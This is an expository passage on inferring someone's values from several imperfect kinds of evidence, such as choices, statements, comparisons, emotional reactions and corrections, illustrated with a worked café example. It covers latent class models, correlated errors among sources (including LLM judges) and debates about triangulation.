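Kharyal and colleagues allow for some of this drift. Their method starts with several fine grades of poor performance and merges them as the robot improves, reasoning that people recalibrate as they see better behavior. They prove that the method finds exactly the reward functions compatible with the ratings, but the proof assumes that each label covers a definite range of the person's true reward, without noise. A rater whose standards drift in other ways would violate that assumption.

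### Emotional reactions

Alice's twinge of regret halfway through the cake could be about the cake, or about an email she has just remembered. Misattribution occurs when the observer, and perhaps Alice herself, connects a real feeling to the wrong cause. The error has no usual direction, since a good mood makes whatever she is eating seem better and a bad mood makes it seem worse.

Adaptation has a direction, because strong reactions fade toward a person's normal level. A person's delight in the week after a pay raise overstates how they will feel a year later. By then the delight may have almost disappeared, even if they would be very unwilling to give up the money. Treating either the early or the late reaction as better evidence of how much they value the raise is a normative assumption, and measuring for longer would not settle which is better.

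When people forecast their feelings poorly, the error is strictly in their expectations, not their emotional reactions, and those expectations then affect what they choose and say. Researchers usually find that people overestimate how strongly an event will affect them. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, for example, 42 participants expected to rate their happiness at 7.05 if someone accepted their offer, but rated it only 6.35 when that happened. However, *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* cites studies in which people underestimated their feelings or predicted them accurately. People are better at predicting the kind of feeling than its strength. As *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* explains, most can tell in advance whether they will find sushi pleasant or disgusting.

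Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, studied ordinary days rather than dramatic events. For a week, 209 people in Australia received nine surveys a day on their phones asking how they felt at that moment. They also predicted their feelings for the next day and for the week as a whole, and looked back on both afterward. These are their average scores for negative feelings, on a scale from 0 to 100:

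| Period | Predicted | Reported in the moment | Remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 29.5 | 23.7 | 29.5 |
| One week | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.6 |

People overestimated the coming week's negative feelings by 16 points. They were better at predicting ups and downs, but on days when they expected to feel ten points worse than usual, they felt only about 2.5 points worse. The forecasts reflected differences between people more accurately. Those who typically predicted ten points more negative feeling than others experienced about eight points more. A learner could therefore learn something from the order of people's forecasts even if it ignored their level.

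In the one-day scores, people's predictions and recollections of their negative feelings match almost exactly on average, but both are about six points above what people reported at the time. A researcher who compared only predictions with recollections would wrongly conclude that people forecast these feelings very well. Moeck and colleagues suggest that predictions and recollections both draw on memory, which is itself biased, and if so, the match comes from a shared bias.

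### Corrections

Correcting something takes effort, and people stop when further improvement is no longer worth it. Suppose an assistant orders Alice's soup with a spiciness between 0 and 10, and she would like it to be 3. Let her dissatisfaction with a soup of spiciness *x* be (x − 3)², and let each point of change cost her 2 in effort or awkwardness. If the assistant proposes *s*, she changes it to the *x* that minimizes

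(x − 3)² + 2 |x − s|.

If the assistant proposes 7, she lowers it only to 4, because lowering it the last point to 3 would improve the soup by 1 but lose her 2. If the assistant proposes 0, she raises it to 2. She leaves any proposal from 2 to 4 unchanged.

Corrections therefore err toward whatever the person was shown. An assistant that always starts too high will end up too high, however many corrections it collects. If it started sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the errors would partly offset each other. The example also shows why silence is poor evidence of approval. Alice accepts a 4 that she doesn't really want, and an assistant that interprets her silence as satisfaction will keep serving it.

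Buttons such as "Show less" have had a limited effect on social media, perhaps because using them takes effort. Milli and colleagues report that platforms receive far less data from these controls and from surveys than from engagement, which makes the controls and surveys harder to learn from.

People may also stay close to what they were shown because it changes their idea of what is reasonable. The nearest well-studied parallel is anchoring, as in the bids for chocolate. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 anchoring studies and noted that the strong, consistent effects found in early studies became weaker and less consistent in later ones. Unlike a random number, though, an assistant's proposal may contain real information. Alice might accept a 4 because she assumes the assistant knows the chef.

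### Causes that reach more than one source

Several of these errors share a cause, and each cause in the table can affect at least two sources. "Yes" means the cause can distort the source directly, and a condition means it can do so only under that condition. The entries are based on reasoning about how each source works, and they don't indicate how large the errors are.

| Cause | Choices | Statements | Comparisons | Emotional reactions | Corrections |
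|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about the options | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wish to look good when observed | If others watch | Yes | Yes | If shown or reported | If others watch |
| Passing mood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One questioner's wording | No | Yes | Yes | If reported | If prompted |
| Common culture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of real consequences | No | Yes | Often | No | No |
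| Effort of acting | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The last two rows correspond to errors described above. Alice doesn't have to pay for what she praises or eat what she points to, so her statements and comparisons may share errors. Inertia in choices and reluctance to correct both come from the effort of acting. If Alice keeps going to the same café and never sends anything back, an observer might count two signs of contentment when both could come from one habit.

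Alice's wish to look good can affect all five sources when she has lunch with her health-conscious friends. She may order the toast, praise it, point to the salads, look pained at the sight of cake and send the second slice back. When she eats alone, she has no audience, so the wish doesn't affect her choices or unreported feelings. An observer can therefore weaken this shared bias by collecting some of the evidence in private.

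Errors from a passing mood are shared only among observations made while it lasts. *Income, personality, and subjective financial well-being* notes that people's momentary feelings and current thoughts can both affect how they rate their well-being. If an observer collects all five kinds of evidence on a day when the person feels gloomy, the mood can bias them all, and their agreement will seem like stronger evidence than it is. If the observer spreads the work over several months, the effects of mood largely average out.

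A questioner's wording can affect every answer they collect. In starting-point bias, for example, the first amount in a series of questions influences the price a person finally gives. *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay* (Burone and Leitner, 2025) investigates this bias in questions about the value of health. If the same questioner also asks for comparisons and begins with the same amount, the prices and the comparisons may shift together.

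Asking one person several questions in a row can also make the answers agree. In the happiness study, 87% of the Denver patients, who answered on paper, gave matching answers about sleep and income, compared with 92% of a national sample interviewed by telephone. The researchers suspect that the telephone survey was harder to follow, so more people simply gave the same answer twice, but other differences between the samples could also explain the gap. To guard against repeated answers, they asked some other respondents only one of the two questions.

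Common culture is the hardest cause to handle because it shapes values as well as errors. Someone raised to admire thrift may choose cheap lunches, praise them, feel guilty about expensive ones and send back anything extravagant. One observer would say that this person values thrift, and another that their upbringing has biased every source. Culture can also change what an answer means. For *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues asked people what they had in mind when answering common well-being questions, such as whether they were thinking only of themselves or also of their families. The answers differed from what researchers had assumed and varied between social groups.

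Political loyalty on Twitter raises the same difficulty. Hostility toward the other side was about as common when posts were ranked by stated preference as when the engagement algorithm ranked them, so users seemed to favor it by both measures. Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. That difference suggested that favoring one's own group was an automatic reaction. Without such a difference on Twitter, comparing the two sources cannot show whether users want partisan content on reflection or a partisan culture has distorted both their clicks and their answers.

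### How one false belief corrupts all five sources

Suppose Alice doesn't eat meat and believes that the café makes its soup with vegetable stock, when in fact it uses chicken stock. On a scale from 0 to 10, a meatless soup is worth 8 to her, a cheese sandwich 6 and a soup made with chicken stock 2. She is 95% sure that the soup is meatless, so its expected value to her is

0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 = 7.7.

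This is 1.7 more than the sandwich. The soup that she would actually get is worth 4 less than the sandwich.

Her choice follows the 7.7, so she orders the soup. She tells a friend that it is the best thing on the menu. When a colleague asks her to compare the two dishes, she picks the soup. She feels content while she eats it, partly because she thinks she is keeping to her principles. When the waiter brings her a sandwich by mistake, she sends it back and asks for soup. Her planner works properly throughout, as she is neither tempted nor showing off. All five sources depend on the same false belief, so a majority vote would be unanimous for the soup.

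When experience reveals that a belief is false, emotional reactions, and any corrections that follow from them, can avoid the error. If Alice wrongly believed that the soup was delicious, her reaction to the first spoonful would contradict her choice and her earlier praise. But if the soup contained chicken stock that she couldn't taste, her reaction wouldn't reveal it. So emotional reactions are a useful check on beliefs about how something will feel, but a poor one on beliefs about hidden ingredients, distant consequences or effects on other people.

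Even beliefs about feelings can take a long time to correct. *Ecological Engineering* argues that people show a strong preference for income partly because they underestimate how quickly they will get used to having more of it. This mistaken belief affects which jobs they take or turn down and what they say they want. Their delight at the first larger paycheck seems to confirm it, and they get evidence against it only as the delight fades.

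This explanation doesn't account for the lean toward money in the happiness study, where the same people favored the better-paid option more often when choosing than when predicting happiness. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked for predictions so that both answers would rest on the same beliefs. An exaggerated idea of what money brings could still have pushed both answers toward the higher salary, and comparing them would not reveal it.

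## Which errors must be independent

Alice's false belief about the soup affected all five sources, so comparing them could not have exposed it. Most biases affect fewer sources. If temptation distorts only her choices and a wish to look sensible distorts only her statements, the two sources err on different dishes. We can then use their pattern of agreement over many dishes to estimate how accurate each one is. This requires conditional independence, which the calculation about cake and toast assumed.

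### Agreement that comes only from the value

Only the sources' errors have to be independent once the value is fixed. The sources themselves should not be independent, because if Alice's choices and statements were unrelated, at most one of them could be evidence of what she values.

Suppose Alice wants 50 of 100 dishes, and her choices and statements are each right 80% of the time, whether or not she wants the dish. She chooses 40 of the 50 dishes she wants. If the errors are conditionally independent, she praises 32 of those 40 and 8 of the 10 she wants but doesn't choose, which is 80% of each group. Once we know that she wants a dish, knowing whether she chose it doesn't help us predict whether she will praise it. Over all 100 dishes, she chooses and praises 34 and does neither with another 34, so the two sources agree on 68. Two sources unrelated to her wants would agree on about 50,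 and the other 18 agreements occur only because both sources depend on what she wants.

Because nothing else makes the sources agree, the amount of agreement measures their joint accuracy. It doesn't show how accurate each source is, since a perfect source and one that is right 68% of the time would also agree on 68 dishes.

### From two sources to three

The same reasoning works for values that come in degrees. Suppose an observer collects several sources of evidence about one person's attitude to many options, and that source *j* gives each option a score of

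xⱼ = λⱼ × value + bⱼ + eⱼ.

The loading λⱼ is how strongly the source responds to the value. The constant bias bⱼ is the same for every option. The error eⱼ is everything else that affects the source's score for that option. It includes noise and any bias that differs between options, such as a temptation that makes Alice choose sweet dishes more often but doesn't affect her choices of savory ones. Collecting more evidence from the same source would not remove that bias, but comparing several sources across many dishes treats it as error.

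The observer then calculates the covariance of each pair of sources, which measures how far their scores rise and fall together. We can choose units so that the value has a variance of 1 across the options. If the errors are unrelated to the value and to each other, the covariance of sources 1 and 2 is

cov₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂.

The constant biases disappear because a covariance depends only on differences between options. This step requires only uncorrelated errors, a slightly weaker condition than independence.

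With two sources, the observer has one equation and two unknown loadings. A covariance of 0.56 could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, or 0.7 and 0.8, or 1 and 0.56. The variances of the scores don't help, because each adds another unknown, the size of that source's error. The loadings are therefore not identified, meaning that even unlimited data would leave more than one answer consistent with the assumptions.

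A third source supplies two more covariances. Multiplying the two that involve source 1, and dividing by the one that doesn't, cancels the other loadings:

λ₁² = cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ ÷ cov₂₃.

Suppose Alice's statements, comparisons and choices have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The covariances are then 0.56 for statements and comparisons, 0.48 for statements and choices, and 0.42 for comparisons and choices. For statements, the formula gives a squared loading of 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The squared loadings for comparisons and choices are 0.49 and 0.36, which give loadings of 0.7 and 0.6. The observer has worked out how much to trust each source without seeing the value or labeling any mistakes. All three sources must respond to the value at least a little, because a loading of zero would make a denominator zero.

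### A bias shared by two of the three

Suppose now that Alice makes her statements and comparisons in front of a health-conscious friend but eats alone. Her wish to look sensible raises the scores of healthy-looking dishes in both of the first two sources, which adds 0.20 to their covariance and brings it to 0.76. The other two covariances stay the same. An observer who still assumes independent errors gets these results:

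| Source | True loading | Estimated loading |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Comparisons | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Choices | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The two biased sources look more accurate than they are, and the source without the shared bias looks less accurate than it is. Alice's choices are the weakest source in this example, but by much less than the estimated loadings suggest. If each source has a total variance of 1, the weighted average that best predicts Alice's values gives her choices about 27% of the weight. An observer who relied on the estimated loadings would give them about 7%.

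The observer can't detect this shared bias from the data, because three loadings can fit these three covariances exactly. Only a much larger shared bias would be detectable. If it raised the first covariance above 0.875, the formula would give statements a loading greater than 1, which is impossible for a source whose total variance is 1.

### What a fourth and a fifth source add

Four sources have six covariances but only four loadings, so the model makes predictions that can fail. Any product of two covariances that uses each source once equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, which gives

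cov₁₂ × cov₃₄ = cov₁₃ × cov₂₄ = cov₁₄ × cov₂₃.

These are two separate equalities, and an observer can check both. If Alice's corrections are added as a fourth source with a loading of 0.5, all three products are 0.168 without the shared bias. With the bias, the first product rises to 0.76 × 0.30 = 0.228 while the other two stay at 0.168, so the observer knows that some errors are not independent.

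The observer still doesn't know which ones. The first product pairs statements with comparisons, and choices with corrections, and a shared bias in either pair could have raised it. Two explanations fit all six covariances exactly:

| Explanation | Statements | Comparisons | Choices | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements and comparisons share a bias | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Choices and corrections share a bias | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

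Statements and comparisons could plausibly share errors because neither has real consequences, and choices and corrections could do so because both take effort. The observer can't tell from the covariances which pair shares errors, and has to decide on other grounds.

A fifth source can show which pair of sources shares a bias, if only one pair does. Suppose Alice's emotional reactions have a loading of 0.4 and an error independent of all the others. The observer can leave out each source in turn and check the equalities among the remaining four. The equalities hold when either statements or comparisons are left out, but fail when both are included, so these two share the bias. If choices and corrections shared it instead, the equalities would fail whenever both of those were included. Several overlapping shared biases, which are likely given the causes of error, would make the pattern of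 failures harder to interpret.

### Yes-or-no evidence

Much evidence about values is a yes or a no, such as whether Alice takes a dish or leaves it. The unknowns are then the proportion of options she wants and, for each source, the false positive rate (how often it gives a yes for an option she doesn't want) and the false negative rate (how often it gives a no for one she does). Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compared the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data. Two sources, for example, can produce four patterns of answers, but only three of the pattern frequencies are independent because all four must add up to 100%.

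| Sources | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three sources are again the minimum. The covariances are used as before, and the last equation comes from how often all three sources give a yes.

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) provided the standard way to solve these equations, which they called slow but sure. They had in mind patient records, where nobody knows the true answer to a question and any recorded answer may be wrong. For Alice, the method would start with a rough guess at which dishes she wants, such as the majority answer among her sources. It treats that guess as true and counts how often each source disagrees with it. It then uses these error rates to update the probability that she wants each dish, giving more weight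 to the sources that erred less, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing noticeably.

Identification guarantees a single answer only when the data are unlimited. In one example that Walter and Irwig describe, five anaesthetists graded patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. This requires estimating 60 error rates, 12 for each anaesthetist, and Walter and Irwig expected the estimates to be unstable except in very large samples.

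Walter and Irwig applied the same model to three radiologists who had looked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. The estimated false negative rates were 24% for the first reader, 36% for the second and 25% for the third. The second reader also had the highest false positive rate. That reader may have been less skilled or used a different standard, or the first and third readers may have made the same mistakes. As in Alice's case, an observer with three sources cannot tell a poor source from an independent one. Walter and Irwig think errors are most likely to be positively related, because clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients.

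A shared bias can even make worse sources look more accurate than a better one. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated two observers with error rates of 25% and a third with error rates of 10%. When 15% of people had the condition and all errors were independent, the method recovered the false negative rates well. When the dependence between the two poor observers' errors was half the maximum possible, the method estimated false negative rates of about 13% for each of them and 23% for the good observer. When 40% of people had the condition, the order reversed only at maximum dependence. The problem is worse for a rare condition because the poor observers' shared false positives make up more of the cases in which both say yes. By the same reasoning, shared errors should do the most damage when a person values only a few of the available options.

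Errors can be dependent even when the sources share no bias. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that every test for a disease may work better on severe cases. Wanting also comes in degrees. Suppose Alice loves half of the dishes she wants and mildly likes the other half, and each source detects 95% of the dishes she loves and 55% of those she mildly likes. Each source then misses 25% of the dishes she wants. If their errors were independent, two sources would both miss 6.25% of the dishes, but they both miss 10.25% because they tend to miss the same mildly liked ones. This dependence comes from a model that has only two levels of wanting, not from a defect in the sources.

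### Two sources in two settings

An observer with only two sources can instead apply both to two populations. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that this is enough to estimate the error rates of two tests if the disease is more common in one population than in the other and each test has the same error rates in both. The second population raises the number of independent frequencies from three to six but raises the number of unknowns only from five to six, by adding its own disease rate.

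Hui and Walter's example compared two tuberculosis tests in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated disease rates were 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and the estimated false negative rates were 3.4% for one test and 3.1% for the other. The sanatorium study also tested 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis and found false negative rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

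That is good agreement, but it checks only one kind of error. Hui and Walter say that assuming independence should be reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But both of their tests are skin tests, read by checking for a raised patch on the arm after 48 hours. Someone whose skin reacted for a reason other than tuberculosis could test positive on both, and results from patients with confirmed tuberculosis can't show how often that happens.

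For Alice, the two populations could be two sets of dishes. Suppose she wants most of what her favorite café serves and little of what a hospital canteen serves. Her choices and statements would then be enough to estimate all four error rates, provided each source's rates are the same in both places. This condition is demanding. If the café keeps its cakes on the counter and the canteen doesn't, temptation will make her choices less accurate at the café.

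Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used a related method on Twitter. They compared randomly chosen recommendations with ones an algorithm had picked. They assumed that the share of posts users valued differed between the two sets, but that users' behavior toward a post they valued, or toward one they didn't, was the same in both. They advised caution, because an algorithm trained to get clicks may pick posts that people click for reasons other than value. The two sets would then also differ in how often clicks wrongly indicate value.

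### Independent groups of sources

The results so far cover a value with two levels, or one that affects each source in a straight line. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, give a more general rule based on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. Suppose every option belongs to one of *r* classes, such as disliked, neutral and liked, and that three sources are independent within each class. For each source, write a table with one row per class, listing how likely each answer is for an option in that class. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number *I* such that, in any set of *I* rows, no row is a weighted sum of the others. The theorem guarantees a unique solution, apart from the names of the classes, if

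I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

With two classes, the ranks must add up to six. No rank can exceed two, so each source needs a rank of two. This only requires each source's answers to differ, on average, between wanted and unwanted options.

For three classes, the ranks must total at least eight. Three yes-or-no sources can't reach that total, because a table with two columns has a rank of at most two. Three sources with a three-point scale can reach it, because each can have a rank of three. Allman and colleagues also prove that five yes-or-no sources are enough for three classes, except in special cases that have zero probability if the error rates are drawn at random. One such case is when two classes have the same answer probabilities for every source.

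Their paper also shows that having at least as many independent frequencies as unknowns, though necessary for identification, isn't sufficient. Three classes and four yes-or-no sources give 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, but infinitely many solutions fit the data because some of the equations repeat information in the others.

Allman and colleagues extend the theorem beyond three sources by sorting the sources into three groups and treating each group's combined answers as a single source. The groups must be independent of one another once the class is fixed, but sources within a group may share any bias. An observer could put Alice's statements and comparisons in one group, her choices and corrections in another, and her unreported emotional reactions in a third. Biases from a questioner's wording or from the effort of acting would then each affect only one group, but a passing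 mood could still affect all three.

Grouping also fixes the four-source example. Averaging Alice's statements and comparisons produces one source, whose covariance is 0.45 with her choices and 0.375 with her corrections. Choices and corrections have a covariance of 0.30. The three-source formula then gives the correct loadings for choices and corrections, and a loading of 0.75 for the average, halfway between the separate loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. It works because it doesn't use the covariance of 0.76 between statements and comparisons, which caused the error. But the observer has to know which two sources to group, and can't learn this from the four-source equalities.

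### Errors that depend on each other in any way

If the observer allows errors to depend on each other in any way, the evidence can't narrow down the true value at all. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider researchers who use several large language models (LLMs) to label texts as toxic or not. The models have similar training data, so they may make the same mistakes. Without limits on this dependence, the true proportion of toxic texts could be anything from 0 to 100%, whatever labels the models give. The proof uses the case where the models' answers follow the same pattern for toxic and harmless texts. Any agreement between the models then comes from a shared cause other than toxicity, so the labels fit every proportion equally well.

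Assuming that toxic texts get at least as many positive labels as harmless ones doesn't help, because the two could still get equally many. Collecting more labels doesn't help either. A method that always produced a valid 95% confidence interval would have to give the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time. So even if Alice's sources agree perfectly, the observer can't rule out that she wants every dish or none without assuming something about how the errors arise.

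Chen and colleagues recover some information by assuming minimum levels of accuracy that researchers have established elsewhere. Suppose an observer knows that one of Alice's sources gives a yes for at least 90% of the dishes she wants and a no for at least 90% of those she doesn't, and that it gives a yes for 60% of all dishes. She must then want between 56% and 67% of them. This calculation uses no independence assumption. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that an analyst who knows the exact error rates can correct an overall proportion even when the sources' errors are related. To estimate how many dishes Alice wants, the observer therefore needs to assume independence only because the error rates are unknown. Outside knowledge about one source, which makes it an anchor, can replace that assumption.

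Judging a single option is harder. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example in which three AI judges vote no, yes and yes, and the analyst knows each judge's error rates exactly. Assuming independence gives a 96.8% probability that the right answer is yes. Accounting for the fact that the first and third judges nearly always vote alike gives the correct probability, 3.8%. The example is somewhat artificial, since the first and third judges vote yes more often when the right answer is no. Still, it proves that knowing every source's accuracy isn't enough to interpret a particular pattern of answers.

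Adding judges may not improve accuracy, even if each is better than chance. In another of their models, when the right answer is yes, the judges influence each other so strongly that they move together, usually toward yes but sometimes toward no. A rule that assumes independence treats a shared move toward no as overwhelming evidence that the answer is no. If half of the right answers are yes and the judges move the wrong way on a fifth of those, the rule is wrong in about 10% of all cases, however many judges vote. A better rule would take the suspicious unanimity into account, but only someone who knew how the judges influence each other could write it.

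The effect also appears outside constructed examples. When Balasubramanian and colleagues combined six LLM judges, a weighted vote that assumed independence was 82% accurate on one task and 61% on another. Modeling the dependence between the judges raised accuracy to 90% and 68%. They could measure this because each task had reference labels, but no such labels exist for a person's values.

Methods for learning values often assume that errors are independent. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops by multiplying their likelihoods, which assumes that the four are independent once the reward function is fixed. This is easier to guarantee for the simulated feedback used in the paper than for feedback from a person, whose mood or audience can affect several kinds of feedback at once.

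### What independence leaves undetermined

Even if the errors are independent, an observer cannot identify the constant biases in the model with loadings. Each source's average score depends on its constant bias and on the average value of the options. Five sources therefore give five averages but leave six unknowns, the five biases and the average value. Each further source adds one average and one unknown bias, so the observer is always one equation short. The observer can still rank the options, because a constant bias shifts all of them equally, but cannot tell whether any of them is worth having. If every source overstates the value of every lunch by two dollars, the observer can learn which lunch Alice likes best but not whether it is worth its price to her.

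The yes-or-no model seems to escape this problem, since it identifies how often each source wrongly gives a yes. It can do this because it assumes that Alice either wants a dish or doesn't. Without that assumption, an observer must decide how much Alice has to like a dish before it counts as wanted.

A bias common to all the sources is more serious. Suppose a false belief shifts Alice's attitude to many dishes, and every source responds to the belief as strongly as it responds to her values. If the belief adds a quarter to the variance of what the sources respond to, each covariance rises by a quarter. The three-source formula then gives loadings of 0.89, 0.78 and 0.67 instead of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so all three sources look better than they are. The four-source equalities still hold, because every product rises by the same proportion, though they would usually fail if the belief affected some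 sources more than others. The mathematics recovers whatever the sources have in common, and it takes a further assumption to identify that with what Alice values.

Even when the errors are independent, the overall sign remains undetermined. The formula gives only the square of a loading, so a result of 0.64 could mean a loading of 0.8 or −0.8. The covariances show whether two sources point the same way, but they stay the same if the signs of every loading and of the value itself are reversed, as in the sign-flipped decomposition.

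In the yes-or-no model, the same ambiguity appears as label swapping. Suppose the data fit a solution in which Alice wants 40% of dishes and her choices have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. The data fit equally well if she wants the other 60%, with a false positive rate of 80% and a false negative rate of 90%. Allman and colleagues regard identification up to label swapping as largely sufficient in practice. That is reasonable for sorting bacteria into types, one of the uses they mention, because it makes no difference which type is called A, but when the labels are "wanted" and "unwanted", most of the problem is determining which is which.

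Hui and Walter choose between their two mirror-image solutions by requiring the standard test to be better than chance, which they consider reasonable if the test has practical value. An observer of Alice could similarly assume that most of her sources are better than chance. This is a weak assumption, because the data already show which sources point the same way and leave only two possibilities. It would even be enough to assume that one particular source is better than chance. Analysts can also assume that most sources are better than chance without noticing, because Dawid and Skene's method normally reaches that solution when it starts from the majority verdict.

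The assumption that most sources are better than chance is weak, but it is still normative. Doctors can compare a skin test with a bacterial culture, but values have no equivalent of the culture, so the data alone can't establish that people mostly choose, praise and enjoy what they value. This is hard to doubt for lunches, but it can fail for people who have reason to hide what they want. A prisoner whose guard takes away anything he seems to like may choose, praise and ask to keep the things he likes least. Only his private feelings would then match his values, and an observer who assumed that most sources were better than chance would get those values exactly backward.

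## Testing whether the sources err independently

Suppose Alice's choices and statements are each correct for 80% of dishes, and both indicate that she wants the soup. If the two sources err independently, an observer who started with even odds should be 94% confident that she does, because both sources are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in only 4%. But if Alice likes to seem consistent, and half the time her statement just repeats her choice, then both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 12%, so the observer should be only 86% confident.

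| How often the statement copies the choice | How often the two agree | Confidence when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 94% |
| Half the time | 84% | 86% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

The more the sources copy each other, the more often they agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence of what the person values. An observer who keeps only the sources that agree best will therefore tend to keep the ones that copy each other.

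### The dispute over varied evidence

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when agreement between different methods supports a conclusion. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of detecting or deriving it. His reasoning comes from reliability engineering. If each step has a 20% chance of error, a three-step argument succeeds only 51% of the time, whereas three independent derivations of one conclusion, each with that same chance of error, all fail only 0.8% of the time.

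This assumes that one success is enough, which is true of proofs but not of evidence about values. If Alice has three independent sources, each with a 20% error rate, at least one is right about the soup 99.2% of the time, but when they disagree the observer doesn't know which are right.

The argument also assumes that the sources err independently, and Wimsatt describes a case in which scientists wrongly believed this of their models. In the 1970s most biologists doubted that natural selection acting on whole groups had much effect, and nearly all the mathematical models supported this view. Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles in which group selection could overpower selection among individuals. He re-examined 12 of the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of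 these assumptions, and five models made all five. One assumption was that groups could differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced. Some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection, so a wish to refute it doesn't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames a habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals. The 12 models resemble Alice's five sources when all of them rest on her false belief about the soup. Counting the models that agreed didn't reveal the problem, which Wade found only by listing each model's assumptions.

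Even with real independence, a new source isn't always better than a second reading from an old one. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, imagine an instrument that is either perfectly reliable, with probability *r*, or a randomizer that gives a positive report with probability *a* whatever the truth. They prove that positive reports from two such instruments support a hypothesis more strongly than two positive reports from one instrument only if

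1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0.

An observer might give each of Alice's sources a 20% chance of being reliable, and think an unreliable one answers at random, indicating "yes" to the soup only 10% of the time. If the observer starts from even odds, a yes from each of two sources makes it 92% likely that she wants the soup, but two yeses from the same source make it 96% likely. An unreliable source would rarely indicate yes twice, so the repetition is evidence that the source is reliable.

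This result depends on treating unreliability as noise. If Alice praises the soup to please the cook, she will praise it again tomorrow. Suppose an unreliable source always gives the same answer about the soup, with a 10% chance that this answer is yes. A second yes from the same source then leaves the observer at 78%, while a yes from another source raises the figure to 92%. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) made this change to the model and found that varied evidence was again better, although more independence doesn't always mean stronger support when sources are partly independent. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that an unreliable source in either model carries no information. Its own model has sources that are accurate but noisy and biased sources whose answers are only partly determined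 by the bias. That is closer to Alice, whose choices lean toward cake but depend partly on what she wants.

Bovens and Hartmann also found that a further positive report can lower confidence, which could easily happen with polite people. Suppose an observer wants to know whether Alice likes spicy food. She wants any given spicy dish 30% of the time if she does and 5% of the time if she doesn't. There is an even chance that she answers honestly. Otherwise she is being polite and says yes to 90% of what people offer her. If the observer starts from even odds, her yes to a curry raises the probability that she likes spicy food to 56%, but her yes to a chili then lowers it to 53%. Few people want both dishes, so two yeses mostly suggest that she is being polite.

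Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016) argue in *Vindicating methodological triangulation* that combining methods can help even when most of them are worthless. Their example is the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who estimated the incomes of Black households in Philadelphia in the 1890s using four methods: what families reported, typical pay in their occupations, how much work they had missed, and how their homes looked. Du Bois doubted all four and, as Heesen, Bright and Zucker read him, put a household in an income bracket when at least three of them agreed.

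Heesen and colleagues treat this as a vote in which the most common answer wins and ties are broken at random. In one of their cases, three methods each select one of four brackets. One method is always right, and the other two select at random. The vote is right 9 times out of 16, while a researcher who doesn't know which method is good and picks one at random is right 8 times out of 16. Heesen and colleagues prove that with at least three methods, the vote always beats a random pick in cases like this, even if the good method is only slightly better than chance. In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin argues that when the methods all give different answers, a researcher should withhold judgment instead of choosing an answer at random.

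Their proofs assume that the methods err independently, and they leave open how much correlated error would undo the advantage. In the case above, the answer is easy to calculate. If one guesser copies the other with probability *c*, the vote is right with probability

(9 − 5c) ÷ 16,

so it does worse than a random pick once *c* exceeds one fifth. For two of Alice's sources that share a questioner and an audience, as her statements and comparisons often do, that isn't much copying.

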